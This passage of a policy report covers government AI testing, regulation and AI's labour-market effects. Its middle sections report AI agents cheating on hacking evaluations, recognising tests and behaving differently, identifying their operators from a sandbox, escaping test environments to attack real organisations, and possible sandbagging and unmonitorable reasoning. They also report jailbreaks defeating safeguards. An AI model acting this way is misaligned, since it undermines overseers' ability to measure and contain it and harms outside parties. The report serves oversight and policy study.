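CAISI uses the same S-shaped curve as the one for time horizons, but it estimates difficulty from which models solve which tasks, not from how long people take. On its published scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has a 91% chance. The method lets CAISI compare models that haven't all taken the same tests, and the centre used it to estimate DeepSeek's missing score. But a single score can obscure large differences between skills, such as when a model is brilliant at mathematics and poor at programming. CAISI partly deals with this by calculating a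 separate score for hacking.

By this measure, GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier, and similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks. In the longer cyber ranges it was more like the older Opus 4.5, so AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The two institutes used different tasks and reached nearly the same answer, which is good evidence that neither made a serious mistake.

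A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 came out two months after Mythos Preview, yet Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high at turning flaws into attacks. AISI warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would soon match that jump. Lower prices also make the gap less reassuring. A full attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could afford about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

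CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Anyone with the weights can remove the model's safeguards, so these results are only a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse it.

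The American models' ability scores come from versions that the public can't normally use, with some safeguards switched off. A criminal may have to choose between a strong American model that blocks many requests and a weaker Chinese one, GLM-5.2, that doesn't. GLM-5.2 could be more useful to that person.

In July 2026 AISI and CAISSI also jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to AISI, they found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. Joint testing lets each institute catch the other's mistakes, and Moonshot might find a joint result harder to dismiss than one from the American centre alone.

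Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after GLM-5.2. CAISSI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, so their finding on safeguards needs an independent check.

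The finding on hacking ability already has some support. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that Japan's AI safety institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). One success is a low bar for reliability, but a reasonable one here because attackers can often try again.

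### Why a test can give the wrong answer

Institutes may lack the time or access to find everything a model can do. AISI sometimes gets a model before its public release, but that version may be unfinished or have different safeguards, and AISI often can't train it further to see what else it could do. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the software and instructions around a model and raised its hacking score by nearly ten percentage points. Testers who have only a few days before a release can't do that, so a low score may partly reflect how little time they had. They often start testing open-weight models only after release. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model became available to download.

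Comparisons with people have their own problems. AISI's task lengths are mostly experts' guesses about how long the work would take, and a PhD holder sitting an exam may not try as hard as one solving a real problem at work. Control groups that don't use AI are also getting harder to find, since ordinary search engines now answer questions with it. If both groups in an uplift trial get help from a model, the trial will understate how much models help.

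Agents can also pass a test without having the skill it's meant to measure. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. If an agent solves 40 out of 100 tasks but uses a shortcut on ten of them, its real score is closer to 30%. Testers can read the records to find these cases, but a long task produces far more text than testers want to read, and automated checks make mistakes.

A model that recognises a test might behave well only while it is being checked. In a few cases, AISI saw models recognise a test and act differently. In April 2026, it put an open-source agent in a sealed-off environment to see what the agent could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

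Making a test more realistic can make it dangerous. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents at AISI took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI later traced an unauthorised supply-chain attack in the incident to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and has since tightened the security of its test systems. In October, CAISSI and two American security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for such incidents. One is to check and strengthen containment before letting the agents continue. Cutting an agent off from the outside world is safer, but an environment with no real websites or people is easier to recognise as a test.

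Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is the hardest case to rule out. Models can do this when researchers tell them to. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were also doing it on their own, and found no model that wrote about intending to underperform. If the search caught every case and the records were a random sample, the true rate would very probably be below about 1 in 900.

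But the search relied on models writing down their reasoning, and AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. AISI doesn't think other methods can fully replace monitoring that reasoning yet. If the same search again found nothing in a model released today, the result would be less reassuring.

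## Whether government findings change what is released

When government testers find a weakness in a model, its developer can fix it, delay the release or release the model anyway. British and American testers can't make that choice. They can only report the weakness to the developer, their own political leaders or the public, and hope that one of them acts. The European Union also has a regulator with power over developers.

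| Who might act on a finding | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Free to ignore AISI | Free to ignore CAISSI | Must give the Commission information and access, or risk a fine |
| Political leaders | The prime minister receives AISI's advice but needn't follow it | The White House chooses whom to consult | The Commission decides for itself |
| Regulator | None for frontier models | None for frontier models, though the Commerce Department can use export controls | The AI Office, part of the Commission |
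| Public | AISI publishes many results, often without naming the company | CAISSI publishes reports on Chinese models and on test methods | The Commission must protect trade secrets |

### What developers do with AISI's findings

Narayan said in December 2025 that AISI works with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used", according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The companies' own documents support the first half of that claim, and companies have little reason to credit AISI with discoveries it didn't make. Developers usually publish a model card or system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and its known risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI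 the AI agency we need*.

The evidence on repairs is weaker. A company can block one jailbreak and still release a model that another jailbreak defeats. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by the end of 2025, so its findings don't lead companies to hold back models until nobody can break their safeguards. At best, repairs make an attack slower and more expensive. That is useful, but nobody has decided how many hours of expert work a safeguard should withstand before a company may release the model.

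Companies also have good reasons to accept this kind of finding. Blocking a known jailbreak may take days, and leaving it open would be embarrassing. A finding that required months of retraining would be a much better test of AISI's influence, because the company would lose sales and part of its lead by acting on it.

AISI needs access to a model to find anything in it. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI got its access back after 17 days. That is a long gap when a pre-release test may last only a few days.

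In Parliament, Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the Anthropic report. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep people safer. He had no legal power to get the model.

### The missing British law

The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years into the Labour government, Britain still has no such law. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the country's protections. They include the lack of a legal right of access to models, a duty to report incidents and a power to stop a release.

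The committee warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". If AISI thinks a model is too dangerous to release and the company disagrees, the company decides. The committee wants a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, new rights for people harmed by AI, and an international convention on safety.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is closer to passing. It would toughen security rules for essential services such as hospitals and water companies, extend them to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This would make Britain harder to attack, but the bill deals mainly with the organisations that attackers might target, and a developer could release a dangerous model without breaking it.

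A frontier AI law would also have limits. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the committee acknowledged that they are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could respond by delaying its British launch by a few months. British customers would have to wait for the model, while criminals abroad could still use it to attack British hospitals. The best argument for the law is that it would give AISI reliable access to models, and other countries would benefit from any fixes that followed.

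The AI Security Institute (AISI) isn't asking for these powers. In October, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to work with developers on good practice that could later become formal standards. But AISI depends on companies' goodwill and so has a reason to avoid threatening them, which means that its not asking for the powers isn't strong evidence that they are unnecessary. After the hacking incident at Hugging Face that involved OpenAI, members of the UK Parliament asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

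### The letter to the prime minister

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, gave its clearest public warning in a four-page letter to Burnham dated 29 November 2026. Burnham quoted their main conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. The directors thought that if development continued as it was, AI might improve too quickly for people to supervise and control it, but they said they were "highly uncertain" about this.

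One reason was that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI thought AI that improves itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". It also wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

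This is a judgement by people who have seen unpublished test results, not a measurement. A lack of evidence that safety techniques will work doesn't show that they will fail, but in some industries that lack would be enough to stop a product. A drug manufacturer, for example, has to show that its product is safe enough before a regulator will approve it, whereas no British official can require this of an AI developer.

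The letter changed the government's priorities within a day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI with Burnham in the chair, and a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham wants countries to agree on four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
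- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The third would give bodies like AISI a firmer role if the final agreement were binding. In the meantime, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent testing. He spoke to Amodei and Hassabis the day before the letter was dated. None of this required a developer to hold back a model.

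The Straits Times reports that Burnham acknowledged the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. If the leading developers keep releasing a new model every few months, several more generations will be out by then. Jade Leung had described this problem in May, in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), saying she was kept up at night by how fast the technology moved compared with the governments that had to respond.

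Ministers have been quicker to act on cyber defence, where they don't need a developer's permission. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) warned business leaders in April 2026, the month of Claude Mythos Preview, that new models could do hacking work "that previously required rare expertise". After an attack on the work and pensions department in November, which Burnham thought AI had assisted, the government ordered a review of every department's cyber defences.

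### CAISSI's difficult year

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced Burns. In May the Commerce Department deleted a part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and did not say why.

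On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, lead the work. The process has several steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified test of how good models are at hacking.
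2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can choose to give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can use the model to improve their defences before attackers get it.

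The order says that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

The executive order doesn't name CAISSI. It only requires the lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST. That requirement was added late, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A draft from May left the commerce secretary out of the consultations and gave the government 90 days with each model, while some industry officials wanted 14.

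Putting the NSA in charge of judging hacking ability makes sense because its staff know which attacks would work against real targets. But the order covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at it but very good at helping someone make a biological virus wouldn't qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers could decline to take part, or that the review could be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about models in federal computers would also give hackers another target.

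A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre, and CAISSI had to stop publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June, asking them to let CAISSI continue its work and publish it "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISSI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's role and wanted the two bodies to work together.

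Fall resigned in July after three months. An official explained that everyone had understood the job to be temporary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by early November, when two former officials described the request for CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

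### What CAISSI stopped publishing

NIST lists several of the centre's publications from after June, including the assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the October guide to handling incidents and the November draft on measuring uplift, so ABC News's statement that the centre has "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The centre has also continued to test models.

NIST lists no separate assessments of new American models such as Fable or GPT-5.6. American models appear in the GLM-5.2 report, but only for comparison. In practice, the restriction seems to apply to assessments of American models, although the administration hasn't explained its scope.

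The public may have lost less than the headlines suggest, because CAISSI rarely published such assessments. Its best-known reports before June were about Chinese models. The joint pre-release tests that the American and British institutes published came from the Biden years. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to models but didn't provide for public transparency.

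The restriction still makes the public record lopsided. An American hospital choosing a model can read about a Chinese model's weak safeguards, but it has to rely mostly on the developer or AISI for information about an American one. It may reasonably choose the American model, but it can't tell how much safer that model is.

### Who decided on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The American government can stop people from using a model. By early July 2026 the administration had taken Anthropic's Mythos and Fable offline by imposing export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. It had also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The administration could therefore interrupt a company's business without the licensing system that its executive order had avoided.

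CAISSI was "only peripherally involved" in these decisions, according to Transformer. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's model could do, and CAISSI seems to have tested it a few days before it went offline. But the officials who first discussed the response were the national cyber director, the treasury and commerce secretaries, the head of export controls and several White House aides. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

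Transformer concludes that CAISSI's tests had little influence on what happened. That fits the list of people involved, though outsiders can't know whether Fall's technical advice persuaded any of them. Transformer also notes that the model cards for these systems don't attribute the discovery of any vulnerabilities to CAISSI. This is weaker evidence, because a company couldn't publish a classified finding even if it had acted on one.

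The episode could make voluntary testing harder. A developer that volunteers its model might learn about a serious flaw in time to fix it, but might also give officials a reason to take the model offline. If the developer can't predict what officials will decide, it has a reason to share as little as possible. Clear rules about which findings lead to which restrictions would reduce that problem and make it harder for officials to favour one company over another.

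### What the European Union can order

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a formal way to base decisions on findings about a model. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can ask a developer for documents and, if those aren't enough, either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If a panel of scientists thinks a model poses a serious risk, it can alert the Commission's AI Office, and the alert can prompt an evaluation.

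If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a demand can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even with these powers, the Commission may start evaluating a model when millions of people are already using it, because developers don't need its approval before a release. Recalling an open-weight model would also achieve little once people had copied it.

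Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies in the autumn how they contain and test their models.

The companies may have a good legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers these incidents. If they are right, the EU's powers are weakest during development, when several of the worst known accidents have happened. The Commission could reply that the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, including risks from developing them.

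The investigations would also show how much even a strong regulator depends on what companies tell it, since the companies themselves made these incidents public. Punishing a developer for an accident it disclosed could discourage others from disclosing theirs. The Act deals with this partly by requiring developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents, so they can also be penalized for not reporting.

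### Secrecy and publication

The administration's caution about publishing is reasonable for some findings. A detailed report on how to defeat a model's safeguards would give criminals instructions. A report on a model's best hacking techniques could help a hostile government even if the developer had fixed every jailbreak. Testers who use classified information also can't fully explain their reasoning without revealing some of that information.

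But testers can usually publish a conclusion without publishing the method. AISI reported, without explaining how, that an expert needed more than seven hours to find a universal jailbreak. Similarly, security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software customarily tell the manufacturer first and publish the details after it has had time to fix the flaw, often 90 days.

The danger of helping attackers doesn't easily explain what CAISSI currently publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI can fix the models that run on their own computers, so a report on an old weakness soon becomes harmless. Z.ai can't fix every downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, so attackers could use a report on its weaknesses for years. If that were the only concern, CAISSI would have more reason to keep quiet about Chinese models than about American ones. The administration may have other reasons, such as hiding how far ahead American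 models are or protecting American companies from embarrassment. Hiding the lead is a real security argument, though CAISSI already weakens it by publishing American scores for comparison.

Publishing findings also gives a tester without legal powers some influence. ABC News compares AI with cars, which American regulators crash-test before publishing the results. A buyer who sees a bad score can choose another car. A company may lose nothing by ignoring a private warning from AISI, but ignoring a public one could lose it customers and would make it harder to defend itself in court after an accident.

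A company that expects bad publicity from published findings may stop cooperating with the tester. AISI often avoids this by leaving the names of models and companies out of what it publishes, which protects its access but also removes much of the pressure on companies to improve. If AISI had a legal right of access, it could name them without risking its next test.

### Closeness to power

A testing body close to the head of government can get a warning to the right person quickly. Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, and AISI is now in the Cabinet Office. In Transformer's view, AISI has more influence across government than CAISSI, partly because of such links and its work with the National Cyber Security Centre. Some hope CAISSI's new connection to the White House will bring it similar attention and perhaps more money.

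Critics fear that officials could soften or hide its findings to please the industry. Burns's removal gives them some reason to worry, since his former employer seems to have counted against him. The restriction on publishing makes the problem worse, because outsiders would have no earlier report to compare with a softened one. Burnham, by contrast, asked AISI to publish its letter, but a prime minister who disliked the advice could have kept it private.

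Congress could protect CAISSI by writing its duties into law. The bill that the House science committee approved in June would do that, and would order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote economic growth. A separate draft bill from Obernolte and Trahan would have CAISSI license private auditors and require frontier developers to hire one, but the developers wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

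AISI's independence also needs attention. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee, which later wrote the report on Britain's missing law, asked to meet the institute. In September the committee complained to de Zoete that nobody had confirmed the request in almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026).

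## What governments can measure of AI's effects on work and society so far

AISI can give a model a hacking task and see whether it succeeds, but economists can't test a whole labour market like that. Instead, they check whether the jobs that AI could do are growing more slowly than others. For this they need a score for how exposed each job is to AI and a record of how many people do it. The studies so far mostly agree that AI hasn't caused large job losses across a whole economy, but they disagree about whether it is already making it harder for young people to start their careers.

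### How to score a job's exposure

One widely used index comes from Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, who published it in 2021. They listed ten uses of AI, such as translation, image recognition and strategy games, and 52 human abilities, such as written comprehension and manual dexterity. Online workers judged whether each use was related to each ability, and their answers gave every ability its own exposure. A job's exposure is a weighted average across its abilities:

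exposure = Σ (A × L × I) / Σ (L × I)

Here A is an ability's exposure, L is the level of that ability the job requires, I is its importance in the job, and Σ means a sum over all the abilities. In an invented example, an insurance claims handler needs only three abilities, and A ranges from 0 to 1.

| Ability | A | L | I | L × I | A × L × I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
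| Speaking | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Manual dexterity | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | | 40 | 24.4 |

The job's exposure is 24.4 / 40, or 0.61. A job that also required the assessor to climb onto damaged roofs might need dexterity at level 5 with an importance of 4, and its exposure would be 0.46.

A high score could be good or bad news, since AI might make a worker more productive or replace them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) therefore adjust for complementarity, the degree to which AI is likely to support the people in a job and not replace them. They estimate it from the job's setting, including how serious mistakes are and whether the worker is responsible for other people. If C is a job's complementarity and C₀ is the lowest of any job,

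adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (C − C₀))

Suppose a judge has the same exposure as the claims handler, 0.61. If C₀ is 0.4, and C is 0.8 for the judge and 0.5 for the claims handler, their adjusted scores are 0.37 and 0.55. The judge's score is lower because few people would let a model decide a sentence, even though it might be able to write the judgment.

The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market*, published in January 2026, used the IMF's figures to compare countries.

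| Share of workers | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| US | 30% | 30% | 41% |
| Average of advanced economies | 26% | 32% | 42% |

Britain has more exposed workers because so many people there work in services. But "high exposure" only means that a job scores above the median for all occupations, not that AI can do most of it. The UK government warned that nobody has extensively checked exposure indices against what later happened to the jobs.

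Exposure to AI also isn't the same as adoption. In mid-2025, only about one in five British firms used AI or planned to, and in the firms that had adopted it, fewer than a third of employees used it. Even among businesses with at least 250 staff, 36% had adopted it, which suggests that at most about 12% of employees at businesses of that size were using it. American surveys that ask workers directly have found that nearly half use AI. Part of the difference is probably due to what the surveys ask, because an employee can use a chatbot without the firm counting it as adoption.

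### Young Americans in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP and together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

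Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

Firms were hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, but they were not firing more of them. Base pay hardly changed. Employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, and was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

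The UK government's January assessment cited an earlier version of this study, which found a fall of 13%. The rise from 13% to 19% exaggerates how fast the gap widened, because the older figure adjusted for shocks to individual firms and the new one doesn't. Measured the new way, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, and they found several reasons for caution. Workers in exposed jobs are more likely to have degrees, so something else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, could look like an effect of AI. Young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for education reduced the difference to nine points. The adjusted figure may understate AI's effect, because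 if AI is good at replacing what people learn from textbooks, adjusting for education removes some of that effect.

The pandemic also distorts the comparison. Exposed jobs did unusually well in 2020, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed ones, and have since lost about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the 2020 gain, and the other 17 or so put young people in exposed jobs below their relative position in 2018 and 2019.

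The most serious problem is that ADP's customers tend to be larger firms with more exposed jobs than is typical of the country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the official American Community Survey, where the margin of error included zero. The evidence therefore doesn't support quoting the 19% as a national figure.

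### What interest rates could explain

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so firms hire less, and some industries are more sensitive to this than others. Suppose 60% of jobs exposed to AI but only 20% of other jobs are in the sensitive industries, where higher rates cut employment by 10%. Exposed jobs would fall by 6% and other jobs by 2%. A researcher could mistake that four-percentage-point gap for an effect of AI, even if no firm had used it.

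The Budget Lab at Yale University has made a version of this argument, noting that finance, information and professional services are both sensitive to interest rates and highly exposed to AI.

To test whether interest rates explained the fall for young workers in the most exposed jobs, Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation had been to rates in the past. The fall hardly changed, from 17.9 points to 17.8. Across all occupations, exposed jobs were less sensitive to interest rates, partly because construction is very sensitive but not very exposed. The sensitivity scores come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they could miss how the 2022 rate increases affected offices.

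The timing is better evidence, because interest rates stopped rising and then fell while the gap kept widening through mid-2026. Rates may have helped start the slowdown, but they do not easily explain its most recent year.

British job advertisements are harder to interpret. Klein Teeselink of King's College London found that occupations one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more exposed to AI had 3.9% fewer job postings after ChatGPT's release. The effect became clear after about seven months and appeared mainly in well-paid occupations. But postings had returned to their original level after around 20 months, which is hard to explain simply by AI steadily replacing people. The consultancy McKinsey found that adverts for highly exposed jobs fell by 38% between 2022 and 2025, but those for less exposed jobs also fell, by 21%.

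Two other British figures show how easily a single example can mislead about AI's effect on jobs. Hospitality, which has little exposure to AI, accounted for 53% of Britain's job losses between October 2024 and August 2025. The number of 16- to 24-year-olds working in computer programming fell by 44% in 2024, which, taken alone, could suggest that AI was driving job losses.

### Why studies of everyone find so little

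The Yale Budget Lab measured how quickly the mix of occupations across the American workforce changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT came out. One way to measure this is the share of workers who would have to switch jobs to restore the old mix. If the shares of people in shops, offices and factories went from 50%, 30% and 20% to 51%, 27% and 22%, the changes would add up to six points, and half of that, 3%, would have to switch. By this kind of measure, the mix wasn't changing faster than it had during earlier waves of technology, and the share of people in occupations exposed to AI was stable.

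Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard came closer to measuring adoption. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Using chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours, even for people who used them every day. Workplaces that adopted chatbots didn't create or cut jobs at a different rate from others. This is better evidence than an exposure score, but the surveys were from 2023 and 2024, before companies made much use of AI agents.

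These results conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. People aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the workers in the payroll data, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19% shortfall among those exposed young workers would be only about 1% of all jobs. A measure of the whole workforce could easily miss that, although it would matter a great deal to young people looking for a first job.

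### Australia's model and its tests

DEWR's *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, is one of the most thorough official studies. It covers 355 occupations in every quarter from February 2015 to February 2026. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 5.6% after ChatGPT came out, compared with 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. But clerical jobs had been shrinking as a share of employment for years, so the department built a model to find out whether anything had changed. In simpler notation, it is

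E = exp(a + b + x × (p × t₀ + q × t₁ + r × D))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E | Number of people employed in an occupation in a given quarter |
| a | The occupation's usual size |
| b | Anything that affects all occupations equally in that quarter |
| x | The occupation's exposure, in standard deviations above or below average |
| t₀ | Quarters before ChatGPT, counted as negative numbers (zero afterwards) |
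| t₁ | Quarters since ChatGPT (zero before) |
| D | 1 after ChatGPT, 0 before |
| p, q | How much exposure changed growth each quarter, before and after ChatGPT |
| r | Any immediate jump when ChatGPT came out |

The important number is q − p, the change in the link between exposure and growth after ChatGPT. There was almost no link before ChatGPT (p was 0.00004), but q was −0.00138 afterwards, a change of about −0.0014 per quarter. For an occupation one standard deviation above average exposure, that adds up to about 1.8% over 13 quarters, which DEWR reports as employment about 2% lower than the earlier trend would have produced. The uncertainty range is roughly 0.3% to 3.4%.

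The model can't detect an effect of AI that is the same in every occupation, because b absorbs it. Its estimate of AI's effect could also include the effects of other things that happened to exposed jobs after 2022. DEWR therefore reran the model with different data and assumptions.

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose the occupations at random, 1,000 times | Negative in just over 95% of runs |
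| Leave out the Covid period | Smaller and not statistically significant |
| Start measuring a year after ChatGPT | Larger and clearer |
| Adjust for sensitivity to the business cycle | Still negative |
| Use the Felten exposure index | Smaller and not significant |
| Use Anthropic's index of actual AI use | Almost zero |
| Measure hours worked instead of people employed | Similar, but just short of significant |
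| Measure job advertisements instead | Positive, but not significant |
| Use a simpler statistical method | No link |

The strongest reason to doubt the effect is that it appears with only one of three reasonable ways to score jobs' exposure, so it may come from the score. DEWR prefers its own score because it was designed for Australian occupations and focuses on automation, and it calls the result a reason to keep watching. The larger effect in the test that starts a year late supports this, since firms need time to change how they work.

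Young Australians have so far done better than the American payroll study might suggest. Employment has grown slightly faster among people aged 20 to 24 than among older people, and the number of software developers has risen by 25% since November 2022. But the Australian survey is too small to track young people in each occupation, so it could miss a problem in a few occupations.

### Findings from autumn 2026

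*Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), which the US Census Bureau published in September, looks at what people studied instead of which job they have. It scores each degree subject by the average AI exposure of the jobs its graduates usually took before ChatGPT. If 60% of a subject's graduates went into jobs with an exposure of 0.7 and the rest into jobs with an exposure of 0.2, the subject would score 0.5. This method includes people who failed to get an exposed job, whom a study of employees in those jobs would miss.

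According to the bureau's summary of *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), early employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13% among graduates of the most exposed subjects. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved into lower-paying industries. That could explain why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found so little change in pay, because they compared pay among people who had exposed jobs and didn't count what people earned after settling for a different job.

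Unemployment figures look more reassuring. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the official monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates are looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. A wider measure that included people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed was nearly two percentage points higher, but it hadn't risen significantly either.

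Both American results could be right. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café isn't unemployed, but has probably lost a lot of income. Fairlie and Wu also looked mainly at graduates as a whole, so the average could hide declines in subjects exposed to AI.

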